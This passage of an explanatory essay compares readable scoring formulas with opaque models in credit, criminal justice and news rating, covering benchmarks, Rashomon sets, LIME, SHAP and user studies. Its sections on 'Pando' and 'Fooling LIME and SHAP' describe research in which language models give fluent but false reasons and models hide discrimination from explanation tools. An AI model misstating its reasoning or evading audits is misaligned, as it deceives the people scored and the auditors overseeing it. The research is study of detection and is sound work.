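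The benchmark favors the opaque models in some ways. The last column reports the best result from all the models, chosen after testing, but a bank would have to choose one model beforehand. Erickson and colleagues also tested every model without first reworking the inputs, a step called feature engineering. Credit analysts routinely cut income or age into bands before fitting a linear model, so a real scorecard could do better than the results in the linear column.

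Other features of the benchmark make the readable models look better than they are. Every conventional model in it is an average of eight copies trained on different parts of the data, and the ratings above also combine several settings. Such combinations would be awkward to print. With one setting, the additive model's rating drops from 1292 to 1236 and the linear model's from 919 to 882. More importantly, the benchmark has no points tables or single decision trees, the models most likely to fit on Rudin's index card. We can't assume that they would do as well as additive models. An additive model with 23 inputs has 23 curves to plot, and reducing it to ten whole-number weights could lose more accuracy.

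Erickson and colleagues also calculate how much lower the best model's error is than a given model's on each dataset. Where there are two possible outcomes, the error is 1 − AUC. On home-equity credit, the linear model has an error of 0.214 and the best model 0.199, which is 7% lower. Averaged over all 51 datasets, the best model's error is 31% lower than the linear model's, 14% lower than the additive model's and 6% lower than RealMLP's. The linear model therefore comes unusually close to the best model on home-equity credit, and people who rely on that dataset will underestimate how much accuracy linear models lose elsewhere.

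### Networks that learn from other tables

Deep networks have since moved well ahead of tree ensembles because of tabular foundation models. These are neural networks pretrained on many tables, and they can make predictions on a new table without retraining. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes one that was pretrained only on artificial tables. To score a borrower, a bank gives the network the new application and the records of past borrowers, including their outcomes, and the network processes everything together.

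In the last step, the network gives each past case a weight and averages their outcomes. If it put weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three past borrowers, and the first and third had defaulted, the new borrower's estimated risk would be 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. This resembles a nearest-neighbour model, and anyone could check the sum. But the weights come from a network with 53 million parameters, so a borrower who asked why the first case counted for 0.6 would get no answer they could understand.

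By September 2026 a successor, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), led the same benchmark with an Elo rating of 1866, or 1910 for a version that computes for longer. RealMLP had 1474, LightGBM 1404 and CatBoost, another boosted ensemble, 1394. These ratings can't be compared with the 919 for linear models in 2025, because Elo ratings depend on which models are included. Prior Labs also reports that its best version beat RealMLP on 96% of the data splits, but gives no figures there for linear or additive models.

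All these ratings come from random splits, in which the test cases resemble the training cases. But an institution that scores people uses last year's records to judge this year's applicants, who may differ. Erickson and colleagues excluded 68 datasets that needed a split by time or group, more than the 51 they kept. Prior Labs tested its model on a newer benchmark that includes such splits. The model ranked first overall, but carefully tuned conventional neural networks did best on the data split by time or group. When the company left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, its model matched them on that data. The newest models' advantage is therefore less certain for future applicants than the ratings suggest, although this doesn't mean that a simple model would do better.

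### What the gap looks like in lending

In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy of 33 methods on 14 loan datasets, some public and some from lenders' private records. They tuned the conventional methods but not the foundation models. The last column of the table below depends on a cut-off, which they set for each model to balance catching defaulters against flagging people who would repay.

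| Model | Average AUC | Pairs gained per 1,000 over logistic regression | Actual defaulters per 100 people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | – | 38 |
| Random forest | 0.739 | 24 | 42 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 35 | 44 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 50 | 46 |

TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets. The last column shows how a difference of 50 pairs in 1,000 could affect applicants. Each model caught about two thirds of the defaulters. If a lender refused everyone flagged, 62 of every 100 people refused under logistic regression would have repaid, compared with 54 under TabPFN-3. These are averages over very different loans, and a real lender would choose its own cut-off. Still, a less accurate score can mean refusing more people who would have repaid, even if the lender can explain each refusal clearly.

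The gain in accuracy from boosted trees to the foundation model is much smaller. Baesens and colleagues treated AUC differences under 0.01 as unimportant. They estimated an 87% probability that TabPFN-3 is better than logistic regression by more than that, but only a 57% probability that it is better than CatBoost by more than that.

The size of the gap also depends on the data. With only 750 loans to learn from, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.673, almost the same as CatBoost's 0.677, while TabPFN-3 reached 0.700. In another experiment, the researchers gradually removed defaulters from the data. When 15% of borrowers defaulted, TabPFN-3 ranked 67 more pairs per 1,000 correctly than logistic regression did. At 0.25%, the difference was 29, and CatBoost did worse than logistic regression. A small lender, or one whose customers rarely default, would gain little by replacing logistic regression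 with boosted trees such as CatBoost.

Logistic regression also predicted the overall default rate much better, to within 0.1 percentage points on average. TabPFN-3's prediction was too low on every dataset, by 1.4 points on average, so a bank with 10,000 loans would see about 140 more defaults than predicted. CatBoost's was too high by 1.3 points on average. Lenders can correct such errors with a separate calibration step. The errors don't matter for ranking applicants, but they do if the public is told that a score of 7 means a 5% risk.

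The 33 methods include no additive models and no single trees, so the loss of 50 pairs applies to linear formulas, and other readable models may lose less. Three of the 14 datasets (card defaults, "Give Me Some Credit" and the German data) also appear in the earlier table. On the first two, the additive model closed about nine tenths of the gap between the linear model and the best model of 2025, and on the German data it closed a little under half. Nobody has yet compared points tables, small trees and additive models with the newest foundation models on the same loans.

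### Why a simple model is often nearly as good

Breiman noticed that very different models often predict equally well, and named this after *Rashomon*, Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The definition of a Rashomon set is short. Let F be a family of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, let L(f) be the error of a model f on the data, and let f* be the model with the lowest error. For a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

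R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

If the best tree is wrong about 32% of defendants and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree in the family that is wrong about at most 33% of them.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr expect a large set of good models to contain a simple one, because it has to if the set covers a wide enough region and every complex model has a simple model close to it that makes nearly the same predictions. The set is like a disc dropped on squared paper, where the points of the paper are all the models in a complex family and the crossings of the lines are the simple ones. A small disc can land between the crossings, but a disc with a radius of at least 0.71 times the side of a square always covers one.

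Both conditions can fail. The good models may form a region so thin and stretched out that it contains no simple model, or the simple family may have no member near the patterns that matter, as with additive models on coupons. For large families, nobody can measure the set of good models directly. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest that a search for an accurate simple model is likely to succeed if several very different methods reach about the same accuracy. The earlier table fits this fairly well. The linear, additive and best models are all within 0.015 of one another on home-equity credit, but they are spread over 0.117 on coupons, where the readable models do worse.

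Noisy outcomes can make the Rashomon set larger. Suppose a complex model is wrong about 5% of cases and a simple one about 10%, and then chance reverses 30% of the outcomes in a way that no input can predict. A model with error e will then have an error of 0.3 + 0.4 × e, because it is now wrong where it was right and the outcome flipped, or where it was wrong and the outcome didn't flip. The complex model's error becomes 32% and the simple one's 34%. The gap shrinks from five points to two, so with a tolerance of three points the simple model now belongs to the set.

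Complex models can also fit more of the noise in their training data. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that when outcomes are noisy, complex models do well on the training data but less well on new cases, so analysts who test properly end up choosing simpler ones. Rearrest, eviction and default all depend on luck and on events after the prediction, and these are the areas where simple rules have done best.

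The pattern reverses where chance plays little part. One TabArena dataset records the noise a wing section makes in a wind tunnel, which follows from physics. The linear model's typical error was 4.7 decibels, the additive model's 1.9 and the best model's 1.1.

However, how noisy an outcome looks depends on the inputs. A default that seems random from a ten-line application may be fairly predictable from years of bank transactions. Baesens and colleagues cite research in which data on the connections between borrowers substantially improved predictions. An institution could therefore find that a simple model matches complex ones on its current data, then collect richer data and find that a complex model is more accurate. Richer data does not always have this effect, since the 12,942 variables in the Fragile Families contest hardly helped. Still, an institution has to repeat its search for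 a simple model whenever the inputs change.

### Equally good models disagree about people

A drawback of a large Rashomon set is that equally accurate models can contradict each other about the person being scored. Two models that are each wrong about 34 defendants in 100 disagree about 68 if they never misjudge the same defendant, while two that are each wrong about only 2 can disagree about at most 4. The noise that lets a simple model match a complex one therefore also allows equally accurate models to disagree about more people.

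In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) measured how often linear models with similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions of rearrest on ProPublica's COMPAS data. Switching from the most accurate model to one that was only 1% less accurate could change the prediction for over 17% of defendants. For 44% of defendants, at least one model within that margin gave a different prediction from the most accurate model.

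Deep networks have this problem too. Training usually starts from random weights, so a second run on the same data can produce an equally accurate network that treats some people differently. With small models, an institution can at least look for the people affected. For example, it could run every tree in the Rashomon set on each defendant and send cases where the trees disagree to a human. Averaging all 1,365 trees would also make the result more stable, but the average would no longer be a simple model.

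### Text, images and sound

Readable models do badly on raw images and recordings, because one pixel or one instant of sound means little on its own, and the same object can appear anywhere in a picture. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) tested models on raw images of handwritten digits. A linear model misclassified 12% of them, and a deep network just under 1%. The Rashomon argument doesn't help simple models here, because people agree almost perfectly on which digit they see, so the labels contain very little noise.

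The loss of accuracy is less extreme for text, because single words have meanings. In *Baselines and Bigrams* (Wang and Manning, 2012), a linear model that used words and pairs of words told positive from negative film reviews 91.2% of the time on a standard collection. A pretrained network in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) reached 95.4% on the same collection, cutting the errors nearly in half. Even the linear model isn't really simple, because it has a separate weight for every word and pair of words.

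More recently, Prior Labs tested its models on 108 tables that include raw text, such as names, addresses and free-form notes. The best version beat XGBoost, the strongest conventional model in the test, on 98% of the data splits, though this figure again counts wins without measuring their size. TF-IDF, a weighted word count that Rystrøm and colleagues class as inspectable, was the best of the standard methods for turning the text into numbers. A readable model could use the same word counts for short entries such as job titles.

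Scores based on pictures need a deep network. On another 40 datasets, half with an image column and half with free text, the best version beat the strongest conventional model on 95% of splits. Most of the conventional models could not read images, so a separate deep network first converted each picture into a vector, which the testers then reduced to 30 numbers. Even a linear formula using those 30 numbers would depend on a deep network for every input.

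## Can a deep network be explained well enough afterwards?

Post-hoc explanations can show much of what an opaque model does on average, but they are far less reliable at showing how one person's score would change. If an institution could explain every score from a deep network well, Rudin's case for simple models would lose one of its main premises. Most of the evidence concerns LIME and SHAP, two methods that work on any model because they only need to run it on altered inputs.

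To see how explaining a model afterwards works, suppose an opaque model rates news sources on whether they have a corrections policy and whether their articles carry named authors. A source with neither gets 40 points, one with only a policy gets 50, one with only named authors gets 60, and one with both gets 90. The institution could print all four scores, but with 50 yes-or-no inputs there would be over a quadrillion, so people would need a summary.

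### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates the opaque model near a single case:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from an article.
2. Run the opaque model on each copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy is closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to these scores. Its weights are the explanation.

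In symbols, if f(z) is the opaque model's score for a copy z and π(z) is the weight of that copy, LIME looks for the short linear model g with the smallest total of

π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over all the copies. Take the source that scored 90, and suppose LIME runs the model once on each of the four possible versions, halving the weight for every feature it removes. The weights are then 1 for the original, 0.5 for each version with one feature and 0.25 for the version with neither. The best linear fit is

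g = 31.1 + 23.3 × policy + 33.3 × authors

so the explanation is about 23 points for the policy and 33 for the authors. If the weight instead falls to a tenth with every removal, the same calculation gives 28 and 38. Both answers are correct for their own definition of "near", but the source's editor would have no way of knowing which definition the institution had used.

A real case can be altered in too many ways to try them all, so LIME uses a random sample of altered copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, warned that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the explanation matches the model on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

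LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy figure did not reveal this fault, but a developer who saw the explanation would know what to remove from the data.

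### SHAP and the Shapley formula

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the features as the players, who share out the difference between this prediction and the average one. The share of feature j is

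φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. v(S) is the model's average score when the features in S have this case's values and the others take values from a reference group. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. So SHAP adds the features one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much the score changes when it adds j.

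For the source that scored 90, let the reference be a source with neither feature, so that the starting score is 40. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Change from policy | Change from authors |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, then authors | 50 − 40 = 10 | 90 − 50 = 40 |
| Authors, then policy | 90 − 60 = 30 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The explanation assigns 20 points to the policy and 30 to the authors, which add up to the 50-point difference between 40 and 90. LIME's weights of 23 and 33 don't add up to 50, and the method doesn't require them to.

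Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division of this additive kind has three desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists them as local accuracy (the shares add up to the prediction), missingness (an absent feature gets nothing) and consistency (a feature's share can't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more). An exact calculation needs every subset of the features, which means 128 for 7 features and over a million for 20. Software therefore approximates, often by treating features as independent. With a lender's data, that can mean running the model on applicants who couldn't exist, such as 20-year-olds with 30 years of work experience.

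The proof shows that the division is fair in a defined sense, but not that people can use the shares to predict what the model will do. If this source dropped its corrections policy, it would lose 30 points, not the 20 that SHAP attributes to the policy. A second model could give 40 points to a source with neither feature, 60 to one with only a policy, 70 to one with only authors and 90 to one with both. It would produce the same SHAP explanation for this source, but under that model the source would lose 20 points by dropping the policy.

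### Different methods give different reasons

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, to the same predictions. One of their measures was the share of the top features that two methods put in the same position. If one method's top three are income, debt and age and the other's are income, age and debt, the agreement is one third. For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of less than a tenth of the top 11 words. A network trained on COMPAS data had only seven inputs, but for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings of those inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants, meaning that inputs one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other.

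Explanation methods can even disagree about whether a factor helped or hurt. One data scientist told researchers about a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often encountered some kind of disagreement between methods. In a separate survey, 14 people described how they dealt with such disagreements at work. Half used rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no answer.

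These results don't show that any particular method is wrong. LIME and SHAP gave different numbers for the news source because they measure different things, and Krishna and colleagues found disagreement even about logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read. In one of their tests, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with large patches of an image, with a correlation of 0.90 between their rankings.

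Because explanation methods disagree, institutions can choose which explanation to give. In a 2023 blog post, Jessica Hullman recounts a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg separated cases where both sides want an accurate explanation from cases where their interests conflict. A lender, for example, has little reason to tell applicants exactly what to change. It can pick from many methods and settings to get an explanation that is faithful by some definition but hides important information. Von Luxburg concluded that laws granting a right to explanation don't address this problem. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the methods agree about them. That would leave the lender less choice, but the explanations could still be misleading even when the methods agree.

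Reasons can also change when an institution retrains its model. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 100 small networks on each of three tables of data, and 20 on news text. The networks for each dataset differed only in their random starting weights. Those with nearly the best accuracy produced almost indistinguishable outputs, but their explanations often differed widely. Some networks also needed up to twelve times as many runs as others before their explanations settled, and the default settings for LIME and SHAP in one software package were too low for many networks.

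The explanations in that experiment may have been right, since equally accurate networks can rely on different features. But a person could get the same score two years in a row and receive a different reason each time. A new points table may also differ from the old one, but anyone can compare the two and see what has changed.

### Models that hide what they do

LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by running the model on altered cases. Many of these cases look unlike any real person, so a dishonest developer can make the model behave differently on them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this weakness to build models that decided real cases entirely or mostly by race or gender, yet had innocent-looking explanations. LIME was easier to fool. The models built to fool it followed the discriminatory rule in every real test case, while those built to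 fool SHAP followed it only in most, and SHAP still identified race or gender as the main factor for some people.

An explanation that shows no bias is therefore poor evidence of a fair model when the seller has something to hide. The researchers had to design their models to mislead people, so the experiment doesn't suggest that ordinary models do so by accident. An auditor who compared real decisions by race would find discrimination this blatant without LIME or SHAP, though subtler bias would be harder to separate from legitimate differences. A published points table makes the trick impossible, provided that the institution really uses it.

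### Why a SHAP value may not show what to change

A SHAP explanation can mislead even when nobody manipulates it. Suppose a model scores borrowers only by how many credit cards they have. The average score is 50, and someone with four cards gets 60. SHAP values must add up to the difference between a borrower's score and the average, so the model's single input gets a value of +10. It gets that value whether a fifth card would raise or lower the score.

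*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every method with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference between the person's score and the reference score (completeness), and where a model is a sum of separate curves, each feature's share must depend only on its own curve (linearity). SHAP has both. The proof takes two ways a model might behave near a person's case, such as rising or falling with income. A flexible enough family of models, such as neural networks, contains a model of each kind with exactly the same explanation, so someone who sees only the explanation can't tell them apart.

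The result limits how well a person can use the explanation to tell a rising model from a falling one. Let p be the chance of recognising a rising model and q the chance of recognising a falling one, each for the hardest model of its kind. Whatever rule the person uses to read the explanation, p + q can't exceed 1, which is what they would get by tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5).

That is a worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the explanations to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and some simpler methods did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did so on images.

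The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where these methods recover the behaviour exactly. People can also change the input and run the model again, which is more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a fairly smooth model responds to small changes in ten features. A borrower who wants to know about one change needs only one run. Even if the score came from a deep network, the bank could truthfully say "with three cards instead of four you would have scored 64". The answer would hold for that borrower, that change and that version of the model.

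### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

In September 2026, Jacob Selbæk and Hugo Hammer published a result more favourable to explanations. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, they argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For each feature, they plotted SHAP values from many cases against the feature's value, then averaged them within 20 bands to draw a curve. To predict a new case, they read each curve at the case's value for that feature and added up the readings, as a person would with an additive model. They adjusted only the overall level. They did the same for LIME, after multiplying each weight by the feature's distance from its average to get a contribution.

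They tried this on 13 real datasets with random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, which are also opaque. They measured R², the share of the variation in the opaque model's predictions that the rebuilt ones reproduced on new cases. A value of 1 is a perfect copy, and 0 is no better than giving everyone the average. SHAP reached 0.80 and LIME 0.54. As a check, they shuffled the values along each curve, and SHAP's result fell to −0.42, so the rebuilt predictions did depend on the content of the explanations. LIME's curves had roughly the right shapes but were too flat. Rescaling raised LIME's result to 0.76 and SHAP's only to 0.82.

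An R² of 0.80 still allows sizeable errors for individuals. If a model's scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the rebuilt scores would typically differ from the model's by about 7 points.

Selbæk and Hammer also measured how well each method predicted the actual outcomes. AUC needs yes-or-no outcomes, which 8 of the 13 datasets have:

| Source of the predictions | Average AUC |
|---|---|
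| Opaque models | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The predictions rebuilt from SHAP put 22 fewer pairs per 1,000 in the right order than the opaque models did. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this loss to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The invented news model has an interaction, because a policy adds 10 points without named authors and 30 with them. If the four kinds of source are equally common, a policy adds 20 points on average and named authors add 30. The closest sum of these separate effects gives 35 points to a source with neither feature, 55 with only a policy, 65 with only named authors and 85 with both. The model's actual scores are 40, 50, 60 and 90, so every source is off by 5 points.

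They proved a general version of this. When features are independent, adding up the average effect of each one gives the best possible additive summary of a model, so anything the summary misses must be interaction. Features in real data are usually correlated, so the result no longer holds exactly. Even so, the predictions rebuilt from SHAP came within 0.005 of an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes, so the curves had captured nearly everything that a sum of curves could. In her talk, von Luxburg noted that SHAP provably gives the right answer for models without interactions, but that in a deep network each SHAP value averages over an enormous number of combinations. Researchers have extended SHAP to report interactions separately, but even 20 features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to report.

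Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin's view. An institution that kept the opaque model and published SHAP explanations would have higher accuracy, and the explanations would give the public almost as much predictive information as an additive model could. They add that this doesn't settle the dispute, which is also about auditing and contesting decisions. Their measure also doesn't assess whether people understand an explanation, so one that spread its content over forty features could score well and still be useless to a reader.

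Another weakness in their argument is that the explanations leave out interactions between features, which they say are the source of the opaque models' extra accuracy. Someone whose score depended on an unusual combination of features would get a list of reasons that didn't mention it. An additive model can be explained without leaving any part out. The additive model in this comparison didn't include the optional terms for pairs of features, so the real loss of accuracy may be smaller than 0.017.

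The evidence also bears only indirectly on public scoring. The largest dataset has 8,192 rows, and none of the datasets is about loan defaults or reoffending. Selbæk and Hammer left out a well-known credit dataset because most of its columns, once converted to numbers, had only two possible values, which makes the curves uninformative. Neural networks were only one of the four kinds of opaque model.

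SHAP did well here but was close to guessing in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, mainly because Selbæk and Hammer drew each curve from many people's explanations. A curve shows where the score rises and falls, but a single applicant gets only one point on it. In the credit card example, the applicant learns that four cards are worth +10, but would need the explanations of people with three and five cards to see whether the curve is rising or falling there.

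### Written reasons from language models

A language model can score an article and then write out its reasons, without a separate explanation method. These reasons are easy to read, but they may not describe what determined the score. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Pando*, using 720 models whose real rules they knew. They trained copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each copy learned its own decision tree, using one to four of the facts, and they kept only copies that were over 95% accurate.

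One third of the copies were also trained to give the true reason for each decision. Another third were trained to give a reason from a different tree that shared no facts with the real one. These copies still had to pass the 95% test, so a model can follow one rule almost perfectly while fluently describing another. The remaining third had no training in giving reasons, and when the researchers asked for them, the answers were often empty or only weakly related to the real rule.

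The researchers then tested whether an outsider could work out the rules. They gave a more capable language model ten decisions from each copy and had it predict further ones. When a copy stated its true reasons, reading them helped at least as much as any tool for inspecting the network's internals. When the reasons were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each input affects the decision improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while several other inspection tools did not reliably help. A regulator who distrusted a model's stated reasons would therefore get only modest help from these tools.

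Zhong and colleagues planted the false reasons themselves, so their results don't show how often commercial models give false reasons, though they cite earlier evidence that language models can write convincing reasons unrelated to what produced their answers. Their setting was also easier than scoring the news, because a rule about four labelled facts is much simpler than a judgement about a whole article. Their copies gave the decision before the reason, so the reason couldn't have influenced the decision, as is true of any scorer that writes the number first.

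An editor can test a written reason by changing the article. Suppose a model scores an article 40 out of 100 and gives the reason "cites no sources". The editor can add sources and have the model score it again. If the score stays at 40, the missing sources probably weren't the reason for the low score. If it rises, the editor should also try adding the same amount of text without sources, in case the model gives longer articles higher scores. LIME and SHAP could provide another check, but Krishna and colleagues found some of the worst disagreement between such methods on text.

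### A reason for one score

The most useful explanation for a member of the public depends on what they want to do. Someone deciding whether to close a credit card would learn most from a rerun of the model with that one change. SHAP would divide the difference between their score and the average among the model's inputs, which may be interesting but is a poor guide to action. LIME comes closer to describing the effect of small changes, if the institution chose sensible settings. A language model's written reason is the easiest to follow, but it is also the least certain to be true until somebody tests it.

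None of these gives people a rule they can debate. For the source that scored 90, SHAP attributes 20 points to the policy, but that isn't a weight critics could ask the institution to change. The policy adds only 10 points when a source has no named authors.

The institution could publish average curves for every feature, as Selbæk and Hammer did. Readers could then discuss the general pattern, but a source with only a policy would calculate 55 points from the curves and receive 50. The institution could remove this mismatch by using the curves themselves as the score, but it would then have an additive model, without the extra accuracy that was the reason for using an opaque one. By Selbæk and Hammer's figures, an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes would do slightly better than one built from the curves.

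## Does the public understand simple scores better?

A short formula helps people predict a score. In experiments, though, it has not made them better at noticing when the score is wrong, and sometimes it has made them worse. People also say they want explanations, but many would give them up for more accuracy, especially in medicine.

### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, or eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square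 foot, while the rest saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment. Differences between the groups therefore came mainly from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first two experiments, participants began by guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-input formula came closest, and those who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even people who saw no weights. A linear formula with eight terms fits on Rudin's index card, so a model can pass that test and still be too complicated for a member of the public. One of the eight weights may have added to the confusion, because it lowered the price for every extra room.

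After seeing the model's prediction, participants gave their own estimate. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price, but they adjusted it. The estimates of people who saw the short formula differed from the model's about as much as those of people who saw the eight-input model with its weights hidden.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for a third bathroom just as it does for the first, so it priced this apartment much too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. The same happened in a second experiment with prices typical of the whole United States. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the strange layout. In the third experiment, participants priced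 every apartment themselves before they learned about the model, and seeing the weights no longer did any harm. The fourth experiment left out that step, and the harm returned, except among people warned about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

The researchers designed this trap by reading the model's weights, and they point out that such a flaw would have been harder to find in a black box. The visible formula helped people who studied the model as a whole, as it helped the doctors who spotted the asthma rule, but it hindered people judging one case after another. Parole board members are in much the same position as the participants. But prisoners know their own records, so they may notice an odd input more easily than someone pricing a stranger's apartment.

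### Do a formula and a diagram help?

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. The models predicted which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, or which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one readable model, either a linear formula or a decision tree, and a random forest, shown with or without SHAP values. For each model, participants predicted the output for one pupil or house and named the model's most important feature.

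On average, people did no better with the readable models and rated them more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed the feature at the top of the diagram was the most important, although they had information showing it wasn't.

Every group received that information, which summarized how important each feature was to the model overall. People with the plain random forest therefore had a short, helpful description of it, while people with a readable model had the same description plus a formula or diagram. The experiment measured whether the formula or diagram added anything to the summary, and for these quick tasks it didn't. The prediction task was also easy to get right by luck, since there were only two possible outputs. Nobody had to work out an exact score or find which threshold a pupil had missed, and a list of important features would be little use for either.

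Bell and colleagues argue that a black box can be both more accurate and easier to understand. Their best opaque and best readable models were within about 0.01 of each other in overall accuracy. The gap was larger when they assumed that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. Of every 100 houses that boosted trees picked for inspection, 85 were above the price line, compared with 78 for the best readable model. But participants worked with a random forest, not the boosted trees, and on this measure the random forest tied with the better of the two readable models, for both houses and pupils. Participants might have done equally well with the boosted trees, since they wouldn't have seen inside that model either, but the experiment didn't test that.

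### Short formulas with obscure inputs

A formula can be short and still mean little to someone who doesn't know what its inputs are. Rizzo, Marcuzzo and colleagues (2023), in *Stop overkilling simple tasks with black-box models and use transparent models instead*, graded the ripeness of bananas at an Italian fruit market. Their decision tree used only the average amounts of red, green and blue in a photo, and it was right 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the best deep network. A rule about the green channel being below 0.6, say, would not help most fruit sellers, even though they know that bananas turn from green to yellow, so the researchers drew the tree's rules as regions in a map of colours, one for each grade of ripeness. They argue that no model is explainable in itself, because different users need different explanations of it.

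An institution can find out which inputs people understand by asking them. For *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people in late 2025 to rate how easy the inputs in two datasets were to understand. One dataset was about customers leaving a phone company, and the other was for predicting who smokes from medical measurements. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest). The type of phone contract scored 1.70 and a patient's age 1.88. The hardest input overall was "hearing (left)", at 3.38, and the hardest in the phone data was whether the customer had a partner.

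These labels use everyday words, but the researchers suspect that people didn't know how the values were measured. The invented score for news sources has the same weakness. "Share of claims found accurate" is easy to read, but a reader who doesn't know who chose the claims can't tell what a share of 0.8 means. One sample explanation that Rossberg and colleagues generated includes the phrase "their tenure of 6487.79 is more than average". The phrase gives no unit, and months is implausible because the customer would have been with the phone company for about 540 years.

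The ratings can also help in choosing a model's inputs. Rossberg and colleagues took the ten most predictive features in each dataset and compared models that used the five people found easiest with models that used the five most predictive. For smoking, choosing the easiest features replaced triglycerides and two liver enzymes with waist size, fasting blood sugar and LDL cholesterol. They tested a decision tree and a random forest on each dataset. With the easiest features, accuracy was between 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points lower in three of the four comparisons and 0.2 points higher in the other.

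This is an easy way to make a score more readable, if it works. But the average rating improved by only about a third of a point, and only 54 of the 163 responses were usable, leaving about 14 ratings per feature. The researchers have not yet tested whether people understand the new explanations better. The ratings also measure how well people think they understand a feature, and surveys about credit scores suggest that this can be a poor guide to how well they actually understand it.

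### Decades of credit scores

If people came to understand a score by living with it, Americans should understand credit scores very well. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Knowledge about Credit Scores has Steadily Declined* (2019), a telephone survey of 1,002 adults, they knew less than people had seven years earlier and felt better informed:

| Share of American adults who | 2012 | 2019 |
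|---|---|---|
| Know that people have more than one credit score | 78% | 62% |
| Know that a low card balance helps their score | 85% | 66% |
| Call their own knowledge good or excellent | 54% | 60% |

In the Consumer Federation of America's *Annual Survey Reveals That Low-Income Consumers Are Most Likely To Seek Credit* (2020), only 33% of respondents knew that a credit score typically measures the risk of not repaying a loan. Nearly half wrongly believed that the calculation includes a person's age. Someone who believes this might blame a low score on age discrimination and never check for the missed payments that had lowered it.

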